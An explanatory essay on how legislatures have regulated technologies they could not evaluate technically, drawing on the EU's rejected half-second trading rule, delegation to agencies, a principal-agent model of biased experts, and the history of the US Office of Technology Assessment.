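# How legislators have regulated technologies they could not technically evaluate

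## What can a legislature do about a technology its members cannot evaluate?

Legislatures regularly make law about technologies that only specialists understand. Few of their members have trained as geneticists, cryptographers or market engineers, yet they have had to decide how laboratories may handle altered bacteria, whether the police may read encrypted messages and how fast a computer may trade shares. Some legislatures wrote technical figures into the statute, some handed the subject to an agency, and some passed no law. A few of the resulting rules have lasted for decades, while others lasted no more than a year or two.

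On 26 September 2012 the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs voted on new rules for Europe's financial markets. One paragraph covered high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. It required every order on an exchange to stand for at least 500 milliseconds without being cancelled or changed (European Parliament, 2012). The committee approved the directive containing this rule by 44 votes to 0, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary record of the meeting of the European Parliament Committee* (2012). (Press reports gave 45 to 0, which was the vote on a companion regulation.) A month later the full Parliament backed its amended text by 495 votes to 15. The half-second rule never became law because negotiators for the Parliament and the member states left it out of the deal they reached in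 January 2014, according to Treasury & Risk's *EU Lawmakers Seal Deal* (2014).

The members knew of the objections when they voted. In Fox Business' *EU Lawmakers Support Curbs on High Frequency Share Trade*, a manager at the exchange Deutsche Börse predicted that trading would thin out and the gap between buying and selling prices would widen, at a cost to ordinary investors. Flanagan (2012) reported in *What's In and What's Out in MiFID II* that the traders' association complained of "emotive and anecdotal evidence". Markus Ferber, the German member who steered the bill, regarded some of the fast traders' practices as predatory. His colleagues could judge whether they shared his aim. They could also see whose interests were at stake, since high-frequency firms accounted for around 40% of trades on European markets.

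The legislators could not check the technical claims for themselves. Some claims concerned hazards, such as how often fast orders manipulate or disrupt a market. Others concerned feasibility, such as whether an exchange can enforce a standstill on every order, or side effects, such as wider price gaps. Legislators "cannot evaluate" a technology in this sense, which implies nothing about their intelligence. They have to ask someone, and the people best placed to answer often work for firms that will gain or lose by the answer. Good advice can help when specialists know the answer, but sometimes they do not know it either.

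### The choices open to a legislature

Legislators in this position have six broad choices:

- Write the technical rule into the statute. The European Parliament attempted this with its 500 milliseconds.
- Pass a framework statute, a law that fixes aims, duties and powers and leaves the technical content to later rules. Under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, governments ban a new substance by adding it to a list, an example given in the UK Parliament's *Secondary legislation*.
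- Attach conditions to public money. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, made safety guidelines for genetic engineering binding on the institutions that took its grants.
- Leave the matter to existing law and the courts. Someone injured by a new kind of product can sue its maker under ordinary liability law.
- Commission advice and wait. Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, has written technology assessments (studies of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options) on subjects such as quantum computing.
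- Do nothing. The first version of the EU's markets directive had no concrete rules on high-frequency trading, as Flanagan noted, and the practice grew without them.

A single bill can combine several of these. The committee that fixed the half-second in 2012 gave the European Commission, in the same article, the power to set the highest permitted ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades. In the next article, it asked the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to draft minimum "tick sizes", the smallest steps by which a price may move. The members set one number themselves and left two similar ones to other bodies. Handing over such decisions is called delegation, and the range of choices the law leaves to the body that receives the power is its discretion.

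Critics of delegation doubt that legislators always delegate to gain expertise. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer 2022) describes a US Congress that has become a "nonactor" on technology. Thierer blames thin staffing, low pay and members who prefer to pass hard questions to an agency and then criticise the result. In his account, the gap is filled by "soft law", which includes industry codes, voluntary standards, agency guidance and negotiated practices that cannot be enforced like a statute. Thierer writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, and he welcomes this outcome more than many would. But he accepts that some harms, above all catastrophic or irreversible ones, justify formal restraint in advance.

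### From a bill to binding detail

In the United States, Congress often passes a statute and authorises a federal agency to write the detailed rules. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the agencies' technical expertise as perhaps the most important reason. The agency publishes a proposed rule, usually takes public comments for at least 30 days, and then issues a final rule that can be as binding as a statute. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. People harmed by a rule can challenge it in court, and judges can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required step. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute,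 and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that courts still respect discretion that Congress has actually conferred. Congress therefore has more reason than before to state expressly in the statute that an agency's specialists should settle a question. It can still overturn a rule by a fast-track resolution, refuse money to enforce it or amend the statute behind it.

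In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopt laws that the Commission proposes. A regulation applies directly, while a directive obliges each state to change its own law. The Commission then adds detail through delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, and implementing acts, which secure uniform application. In finance, specialists at ESMA and its sister agencies draft many of these acts as technical standards, detailed specifications that a law can make binding, and the Commission adopts them. The European Commission's *Regulatory process in financial services* traces this system to 2001, when the EU decided to keep its slow legislative procedure for framework principles. The basic law must state the purpose, content, scope and duration of any power to adopt delegated acts. The power lasts five years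 in most cases, according to *Use of delegated acts in European legislation*, a guide from KAN, a German body concerned with standards for workplace safety. The Parliament and the Council generally have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can stop it, though the Parliament needs a majority of all its members. The EU's Court of Justice can review whether the detail conforms to the basic law. Hörauf and Kapotwe (2025), in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, count around 430 such measures that EU financial laws empowered the Commission to adopt in the last legislature.

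In the United Kingdom, Acts of Parliament empower ministers to make regulations, mostly as "statutory instruments". Ministers and other authorised bodies make about 3,500 of these a year, of which Parliament needs to consider only about 1,000. The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation* attributes the practice to Parliament's lack of time and capacity to legislate at the pace and level of detail that modern government requires. Most instruments that come before Parliament follow the "negative" procedure, in which the minister signs the instrument and it stands unless either House rejects it, usually within 40 days. About a quarter need active approval. The House of Commons refers most of those to a temporary committee of 16 to 18 members, who are usually not experts in the subject and rarely use the full 90 minutes allowed for debate, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary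 legislation*. With very few exceptions, neither House can amend an instrument. Between 1950 and June 2022 the two Houses rejected 16 instruments. That figure probably understates Parliament's influence, because ministers may withdraw or soften a proposal they expect to lose, but it is hard to see it as evidence of close technical scrutiny. Courts can also review whether a minister stayed within the Act.

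Under these review procedures, legislators can vote on a finished text. A member who suspects that one figure in it is wrong can try to block the whole rule or let it pass, but choosing wisely requires the technical judgement that delegation was meant to supply.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing makes all six choices harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. Society can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that change is slow and expensive (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). His example was the motor car. In 1908 governments could easily have reshaped its design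 and use, but nobody could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. By 1980 everyone knew about the smog, but whole cities depended on cars.

High-frequency trading had reached the later stage by the time of the Brussels vote. Its firms already supplied a large part of the market's volume, and the exchanges, by their own account, courted them. The dilemma differs from what writers on regulation call the pacing problem, the more familiar complaint that technology moves faster than law. A legislature that worked twice as fast would catch up with change, but in 1908 it still would not have known what cars would do.

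Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. The nearest equivalents in legislation are the review clause, which requires re-examining a rule at a set date, and the sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The EU's five-year delegations work in a similar way.

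Keeping a technology correctable costs money, because someone has to monitor for errors and keep alternatives available. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy argued that nobody can estimate those costs at the start if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed. In 1908, no one could have priced a system for monitoring car exhaust, since no one knew that exhaust would matter. A government that knew nothing would have no reason to prefer the correctable path over any other. Croy concluded that prediction comes in degrees, and that while knowledge is scarce a society should keep some correctable options among those it pursues. A review clause is therefore most useful to a legislator when someone has also decided what to measure before the review date.

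Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but not crippling. The legal scholar Edward Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a new technology often does harm through a familiar mechanism. A factory process may be novel while the pollutants leaving its chimney are well known, and regulators can act on the pollutants. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to calculate, but they are concentrated in relatively few facilities or standard designs, run by competent operators who can build in layers of protection. Parson says societies have also managed fairly well the risks that arise from scientific research itself, before anyone sells a product. The difficult group includes dangers with newly identified causes, dangers that depend on how people and institutions react, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Even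 in the easier group, controls usually came late and then caught up, which works only where the damage stays reversible in the meantime.

### Durable, effective and good

Here, a rule counts as durable if no court struck it down, no authority abandoned it, and either it stayed in force for at least ten years or its makers revised it by its own procedure. The ten-year threshold is a convention. It covers two terms of the European Parliament and gives most technologies time to change while the rule is in force.

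A rule is effective if it achieves what its makers wanted, and good if it achieves something worthwhile without unacceptable drawbacks. A rule's age doesn't show that it is either. Had the half-second rule passed, it might have lasted twenty years while making every trade more expensive, if Deutsche Börse's prediction was right. A temporary ban might achieve its purpose in eighteen months and expire as planned. Rules also survive because nobody reviews them. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. Some of those rules may have needed no change, and the figures alone don't show which ones were neglected.

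Durability is still a useful first measure because we can mostly determine it from dates and court judgments. Judging whether a rule was effective requires estimating what would have happened without it, and judging whether it was good also requires agreeing on its purpose, which the people who fought over it usually did not do.

### Four technologies

Recombinant DNA is the technique, developed in the early 1970s, of joining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists who warned of its possible dangers were also the people who wanted to do the experiments. Congress debated bills but passed none, so the work was regulated largely through conditions on research grants, while several European governments regulated it by law.

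For decades, cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages, was mainly the work of intelligence agencies, especially the US National Security Agency. From the 1970s, banks and then ordinary computer users needed it too, and governments had to decide who would set common standards. In the 1990s, the US government promoted a scheme that would have let the police read encrypted messages.

High-frequency trading spread through share markets in the 2000s, and trading firms and exchanges held most of the detailed knowledge of how it worked. American and European authorities tightened their rules after 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

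In the second half of the 1990s, when most American households were still offline, Congress wrote early internet rules directly into statutes, covering indecent material, copyright and websites' liability for what their users post. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the indecency rules in 1997, but other parts of the same legislation lasted for decades.

In all four cases, legislators relied on people with a stake in the answer for their facts, and had to decide whether to act while the technology was still changing. Enough years have passed in each case to see which rules lasted. The cases differ in who held the technical knowledge: university scientists, a secretive state agency, trading firms, or the engineers and companies building a new network. Legislators also chose differently among the six options, sometimes for the same technology in different countries, so we can compare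 regulatory arrangements as well as technologies. All four cases involve the United States, so its strong courts and constitutional protection of speech affect the record more than they would in a wider sample.

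## When is it better to let experts decide than to write the rule into law?

Legislators who hand a technical question to specialists can draw on knowledge they lack, but they give up some control over the answer, and the specialists' goals may differ slightly from their own. An engineer with a career in the industry may prefer looser rules. Government specialists can be biased too, as in the United States, where the agency that knew most about codes also had the job of breaking them.

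The standard economic model of this trade-off goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. As *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) describes it, a principal (here the legislature) has the authority to decide, and an agent (the expert) knows the facts on which the right decision depends. The principal cannot pay the agent by results and can only choose which decisions the agent may take.

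### A worked example

Suppose a legislature must decide how strict to make a safety rule, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. The legislators know only that the right strictness, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to 6. Their loss is the square of the gap between the rule and t, so a rule 4 units off is four times as bad as one 2 units off. An expert knows t exactly but always wants a rule 3 units laxer than t.

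If the legislators write the rule themselves, their best choice is the middle, 0. Their expected loss is then the average of t² over the range, which is 36/3 = 12. If they give the expert full discretion, the expert always sets the rule at t − 3, and the loss is always 9.

Legislators can also give the expert discretion above a statutory floor of −3. Half the time, t is above 0, so the expert wants a rule above −3, the floor makes no difference and the loss is 9. The other half of the time, t is between −6 and 0, and the expert wants a rule below −3 but has to set it at −3. The gap between the rule and t is then at most 3, and its square, the loss, averages 3. The average loss overall is 6.

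No other floor does better. This one binds only when t is between −6 and 0, so the best guess for someone who knows only that the expert wants to go lower is −3, the middle of that range. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, considered every possible set of permitted decisions and found that the best one is a single unbroken range.

More generally, let t range from −R to R and let the expert's bias be b. A fixed rule loses R²/3 and full discretion loses b², so full discretion beats the fixed rule when b is below R/√3, or about 0.58R. In the example the threshold is about 3.46. The best floor is b − R, and it loses b²(1 − 2b/3R), which is less than the fixed rule loses for any bias smaller than R. With R at 6, the expected losses are:

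| Expert's bias | Fixed rule at 0 | Full discretion | Discretion above the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.9 (floor at −5) |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 (floor at −3) |
| 5 | 12 | 25 | 11.1 (floor at −1) |

A floor adds almost nothing when the expert nearly shares the legislators' aims. When the expert's bias is 5, a floor makes delegation worthwhile, and without it delegation does twice the damage of a rule the legislators write without expert knowledge.

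This all assumes that the expert knows t. An expert who does not know t either, and who wants to be 3 units laxer than the most likely answer, picks −3. The loss is then 21, of which 12 comes from not knowing t and 9 from the bias. The floor of −3 does not help, because the expert's choice already satisfies it.

### What the numbers mean for a law

*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives American examples of a fixed rule, discretion, and discretion with a limit. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11%. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide what was best. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs by up to 50%. Congress could set that limit without knowing the right tariff on any product, as long as it had a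 rough idea of how large a cut would be too large and whether the president was likely to favor higher or lower tariffs.

A floor doesn't protect legislators who misjudge which way the expert leans. If the expert in the example wants rules 3 units stricter, the floor never binds and the loss goes back to 9; the law needed a ceiling. A floor can do more harm when the technology changes. Suppose the expert wants laxer rules, as first assumed, but t now lies between −12 and 0. The expert always wants to go below the floor, so the rule stays at −3 and the loss rises to 21, while the loss under full discretion is still 9. Under the fixed rule at 0, the loss is now 48. Congress ran the risk of technological change when it wrote the details of its early internet laws itself. A statutory limit is most useful when somebody has a duty to revisit it.

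The case of the ignorant expert resembles the first years of recombinant DNA research, when biologists could not say how dangerous their experiments were. Delegation looks foolish there if judged on a single decision, but experts learn. If the expert finds out t after one year and may then revise a ten-year rule, the average yearly loss is 10.2, compared with 12 under the fixed rule. Delegating to an ignorant expert makes sense only when the expert will do the research and can revise the rule.

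Legislatures also find it hard not to interfere after they delegate. Arve and Honryo asked what happens if an expert who dislikes the limit can come back, disclose the facts and bargain over the case at hand. The expert does so whenever the limit is restrictive enough, and eventually the two sides bargain over every case. This can benefit the legislature. If both sides' wishes carry equal weight, the rule ends up 1.5 units too lax and the loss is only 2.25. If the expert's wishes carry more than about 82% of the weight, the legislature would have done better with a limit that nobody could reopen. The calculation assumes that legislators can check the facts the expert discloses, which they often cannot do on a technical subject.

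### What Congress hands over

The need for expertise explains only part of what legislators delegate. Epstein and O'Halloran compare the choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write policy in its committees, which takes time and encourages vote-trading, or delegate it to an agency that may have its own agenda. Members choose whichever helps them more politically, especially in winning re-election.

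Airline safety is an easy case for delegation because it is technical, almost everyone wants fewer accidents, and legislators get blamed for crashes but no credit for safe years. Taxation is technical too, but members of Congress keep the power to grant tax breaks to particular industries because it is valuable. Of 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, three delegated substantive authority. Epstein and O'Halloran found the same pattern in 257 important postwar laws. Bills from the House's tax committee were among those that delegated least, and bills from its Armed Services Committee delegated most. They also found that Congress delegates less, and attaches more constraints, when the president belongs to the other party. That fits the model, since a hostile president means a larger bias.

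Legislators sometimes delegate a decision because they would make it badly themselves, even though they are able to make it. By the late 1980s many in Congress accepted that some military bases had to close, but members fought for the bases in their own districts. A 1988 law gave the choice to a commission, and the defence secretary and then Congress had to accept or reject its whole list. The commission proposed closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly defeated an attempt to block the closures. The arrangement worked because the law limited legislators as well as the commission.

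### Keeping hold of a delegate

Congress cannot always control an agency by watching it and correcting its mistakes, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), which builds on their 1987 article. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a compromise, and the agency then issues a rule closer to what the president wanted. The House and the Senate can pass a bill to restore the compromise, but the president will veto it. Any rule that at least one of the three prefers to the original deal is safe from reversal, unless Congress has the votes to override a veto. Even when all three dislike the agency's rule, they now bargain from a new starting point and will probably reach a different compromise.

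McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect legislators to rely on controls that work before the agency decides:

- *Procedures.* A duty to announce a proposal, take comments, hold hearings and publish reasons slows an agency down, which gives legislators and their constituents time to object.
- *Burden of proof.* A drug maker must show that its product is safe before selling it. Under the chemicals law of the time, the regulator had to show that a product was dangerous. The same scientific uncertainty helped the public in one case and the manufacturer in the other.
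- *Budgets.* An agency with money for its own research depends less on data from the firms it regulates. Congress can also attach a rider to a spending bill that forbids work on a particular rule.
- *Reporting and "fire alarms".* Legislators lack the time to patrol every agency, so they order reports and make it easy for affected groups to complain.
- *Appointments.* The Senate confirms senior officials, but the president picks them and can usually dismiss them. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expected Congress to build in protection against presidential influence.

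Congress's power to veto agency decisions has become weaker. Many older statutes let a single house cancel an agency's decision, but the Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A resolution to overturn a rule now has to pass both houses and go to the president.

Congress's controls over the agencies it delegates to are less precise than they look. The political scientist Steven Balla tested one of them in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), using a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. If procedures tilted decisions towards the groups Congress meant to help, the agency should have responded more to public comments from doctors who stood to gain, but it responded more to those who expected cuts. This was only one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in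 other ways. Epstein and O'Halloran are also wary of heavy supervision, because officials who expect Congress to overrule them have less reason to acquire expertise. Members who had no time to learn a subject when they delegated it will also not have time to learn it when they supervise the agency.

### Objections to delegation

The oldest complaint about letting experts decide is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in 1969 that Congress had abdicated to officials who grew close to organised interests, to the public's detriment. In the model, capture increases the expert's bias, perhaps so much that even a rule written by uninformed legislators would be better. High-frequency trading, where the regulated firms knew the most, shows how easily this might happen. Procedures do not reliably prevent capture. McCubbins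 and colleagues describe legislators who "stack the deck" so that an agency keeps listening to the groups that won the original vote, which an outsider might fairly call deliberate capture.

Epstein and O'Halloran reply that critics should compare an agency with the realistic alternative, a congressional committee. An industry that cannot get a friendly regulation from an agency may get a tax loophole or a clause in a bill from Congress. This is a good argument against abolishing delegation, but it is weaker where failure is hard to see. Crashes expose a captured airline regulator, whereas a captured regulator of share trading might cost each investor a fraction of a cent for years, unnoticed.

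Some delegates are not experts. A 2018 law, for example, gave Michigan's Environmental Rules Review Committee significant power over environmental rules despite its limited expertise. Zoldan (2020), who discusses the committee in *Delegation to Nonexperts*, argues that such bodies are even harder to hold accountable than agencies, have less opportunity than private delegates to serve their own interests, and are apt to make arbitrary rules. The model supports the last point. An unbiased nonexpert who picks 0 loses 12, the same as the legislature, but one who picks a number at random from the range loses 24, more than the biased and ignorant expert.

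Another objection is that choosing between statute and agency leaves out judges. In *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov (2019) separate risky technologies from uncertain ones. With a risky technology, such as self-driving cars, people know what can go wrong, such as collisions, but not how often. They think courts suit this case because litigants supply the facts, so judges don't have to gather them. With an uncertain technology, such as 3D printing, nobody can list the possible harms. Costs and benefits can't be calculated, so the choice depends on how much uncertainty a society will tolerate. Kołacz and colleagues would leave that choice to an elected legislature, because its job is to combine people's preferences.

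Their claim about uncertain technologies agrees with the model, in which delegating to an ignorant expert gives worse results than a fixed rule. Their case for courts is weaker, by their own reasoning. A smoker suing for £50,000 will not pay for a £100,000 study, however useful it would be to others, whereas a parliament can commission it. Courts also generally act only after harm has occurred, which is tolerable for a dented car but much less so for irreversible harm. An agency can commission studies and collect facts from complaints, which may be why legislatures so often turn to one.

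The most serious objection to delegation is constitutional. *The Paradox of Parliamentary Supremacy* (Lindseth, 2004) traces how the German and French parliaments of the 1920s and 1930s, believing they could delegate without limit, gave the executive ever broader powers until dictatorship replaced parliamentary government, in Germany in 1933 and in France in 1940. After the war both countries put limits on delegation into their constitutions. Article 80 of the German constitution requires any statute that gives ministers power to specify that power's content, purpose and extent. The United States allowed broad delegation but subjected it to procedural and judicial controls.

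### American law on delegation since 2024

The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much legislative power since 1935. The doctrine that would allow it to, known as nondelegation, seemed close to revival in 2019, when four justices signalled their interest in *Gundy v. United States*. Zoldan thought a revival likely. But in June 2025 the Court declined to revive it, by six votes to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies to pay for service to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers wanted a numerical cap. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion held that the word "sufficient" was enough of a limit, because it bars the commission from collecting either less or more than the programmes need.

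Congress can still delegate broadly, but after *Loper Bright* a vague phrase may give a court discretion that Congress meant for an agency.

The most recent change affects who controls the officials to whom Congress delegates decisions. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the Court regarded as an expert body, from dismissal without cause. President Trump dismissed two commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies went to court over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices sided with the president and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote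 for the majority that the president must be able to remove at will any official who exercises his power. In the Court's view, freeing officials from the president does not lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and often only makes them more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. Legal experts had long expected the ruling because the justices had been weakening the 1935 precedent for years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

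The justices left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is different. On the same day, they voted five to four to uphold an order that stopped the president from removing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, according to Ballotpedia. That ruling was narrow and was based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

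This means a delegate's bias may now change with each president. Suppose the expert's bias in the worked example is 1 under a friendly president and 5 under an unfriendly one, with equal chances of each. The average bias is still 3, but the expected loss under full discretion is now 13, more than the fixed rule's 12, because loss rises disproportionately with the size of the error. Adding a floor of about −2.4 to the statute lowers the expected loss to 6.9.

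## Who gives legislators technical advice, and does it change what they do?

Legislators can hire someone to explain the facts and still make the decision themselves. In the worked example, a legislature that learned the right strictness would set the rule at that level and lose nothing, while delegation with the best floor still lost 6. That gain depends on legislators believing the adviser and acting on the advice.

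The most ambitious attempt to give legislators technical advice was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. It produced about 750 publications, including full studies, background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). They covered subjects including missile defence and, in 1994, computer network security. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and temporary staff and contractors brought the total to around 200. By the OTA's own account, more than half of them had doctorates. Its 1995 budget was $21.3 million.

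### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was voting on growing science budgets, including the moon programme, and most of its technical testimony came from the agencies that wanted the money. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because it wanted advice independent of the executive branch.

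Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the first bill in 1970, also wanted early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Opponents suspected regulation in disguise and called the idea "technology arrestment". Some members also feared that an expert body would take over their own powers. The sponsors reassured both groups by promising that the office would only supply information, not make policy. Kunkle thinks Congress kept such tight control that OTA mostly answered requests and never became the independent early-warning system Daddario wanted.

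### How a study worked

A committee chair usually requested a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), either personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's director and its governing board could also propose topics, but ordinary members could not. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that in practice the chair and the senior minority member usually asked together. OTA's staff then checked whether they had the resources, whether they could answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan.

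The director took the proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which made the final decision. Six senators and six representatives sat on it, with equal numbers from each party, and the director attended without a vote. The chair alternated between the two houses.

Once its board approved a study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had staff and contractors do the research with the help of an advisory panel. OTA put experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another on the same panel. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*. These outsiders could criticise a draft, but OTA alone was responsible for its conclusions. Staff and outside experts reviewed the finished text, the director approved it, and the board received it before release.

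An OTA report could run to hundreds of pages. It set out several policies and their likely consequences, but OTA was forbidden to recommend one. A study normally took 18 months to two years, as Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*.

In the 1970s, members of the congressional board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had their own aides working inside the agency, and by 1977 a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The board's Republican vice chair resigned, and Congress cut the agency's budget. The board then stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made staying out of party fights a priority.

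### Did the studies change laws?

The Office of Technology Assessment's October 1985 report on electronic surveillance, *Federal Government Information Technology*, is the best case for checking whether technical advice changes what legislators do. Federal wiretap law dated from 1968 and protected spoken conversations, and it had many gaps in covering new technologies such as electronic mail and mobile phones. The report's options for Congress included two bills then under discussion, one on electronic communications and one on video surveillance, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Federal Government Information Technology*.

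Congress passed the first bill as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in October 1986, a year after the OTA report, which appears in the legislative history that IP Mall, a law school archive, compiled for the act. The sponsors had introduced their bill in the Senate in September 1985, before the report came out, and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on the subject a year before that. The video bill had the same report behind it and never became law. OTA may have helped members understand the problem or settle details, but these dates cannot show that it did.

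The rest of the evidence is testimony. Leary wrote that OTA's studies had played "pivotal roles" in debates on medical research, genetic engineering and nuclear defence, but he named no vote that any of them changed. OTA's supporters told him that both sides often quoted the same report in floor debates, which they took as proof of impartiality. It could equally mean that members picked out whatever suited a position they already held. In 1979 the chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA passed on his colleagues' complaint that most of the studies gathered dust in a warehouse. Neither OTA's supporters nor its critics compared laws that had an OTA study behind them with similar laws that had none.

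### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut waste, starting with Congress itself. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made three arguments against it.

The first argument for closing the Office of Technology Assessment was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Defenders answered that the Research Service was busy with members' daily requests and that the Accounting Office employed auditors, not scientists.

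The second criticism was that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, chairman of the House Science Committee, said its reports arrived after Congress had already written the laws. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened, but said his staff gave interim reports and testimony when committees asked for them.

The third was bias. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that doubted President Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper, and they advised him to let it stand. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused some of OTA's staff of setting out to discredit the plan, though it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper. Some Republicans never forgave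 OTA for this episode.

None of these charges seems to have decided the matter. Packard himself said that OTA "has done a good job", and a Heritage witness called its work good and useful in 1995 testimony to Congress that recommended abolishing it. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, conclude that the main motive was symbolic. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted Congress to give up an agency of its own before it cut the executive branch. Abolishing OTA saved less than one per cent of Congress's budget. The office also had few supporters in Congress. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Most members could not order a study, and many of the new committee chairs barely knew the office.

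Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save OTA by moving a smaller version of it, with a third less money, into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a transfer, but the Senate's appropriations committee said it would harm the research service, and the Librarian of Congress, who oversees that service, also opposed it. The final law closed the office, which stopped work at the end of September 1995. Congress never repealed the statute that created OTA, so it still legally exists but has no money or staff.

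### Who advises now

The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, had about 600 staff in 2020, including some 320 analysts and lawyers. Any member can ask it a question, and it usually answers within hours, days or weeks. It has no mandate to carry out technology assessments.

Congress gradually gave the job of technology assessment to the General Accounting Office, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. After a 2002 trial study on using biometrics at the border, GAO published 16 technology assessments up to April 2020. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced 750 publications, but the totals are not directly comparable because OTA's includes many shorter papers. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The team also audits federal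 programmes, and critics doubt that an institution built around audits will ever be comfortable exploring what a technology might do in ten years.

Congress also commissions studies from the National Academies, a group of private bodies whose research council produced a major report on cryptography in 1996. Their committees usually try to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many members of Congress would rather get a trustworthy account of their options and make the choice themselves.

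Three European offices opened while OTA was still running and have outlived it. None has come near its size.

| Body | Who sets the agenda | Who does the work | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–1995 | Committee chairs, with a two-party board's approval | Staff, contractors and outside panels | Long report with options |
| Congressional Research Service | Any member or committee | Staff analysts | Quick answers and short reports |
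| GAO science and technology team, since 2019 | Congress, by request or by law | Staff specialists, with outside experts | Technology assessments and audits |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Small staff and doctoral students on placement | Four-page briefing |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel, since 1987 | Members of the Parliament | Outside researchers under a small secretariat | Study with policy options |
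| German parliament's technology assessment office, since 1990 | The parliament's research committee | A research institute under contract | Long report |

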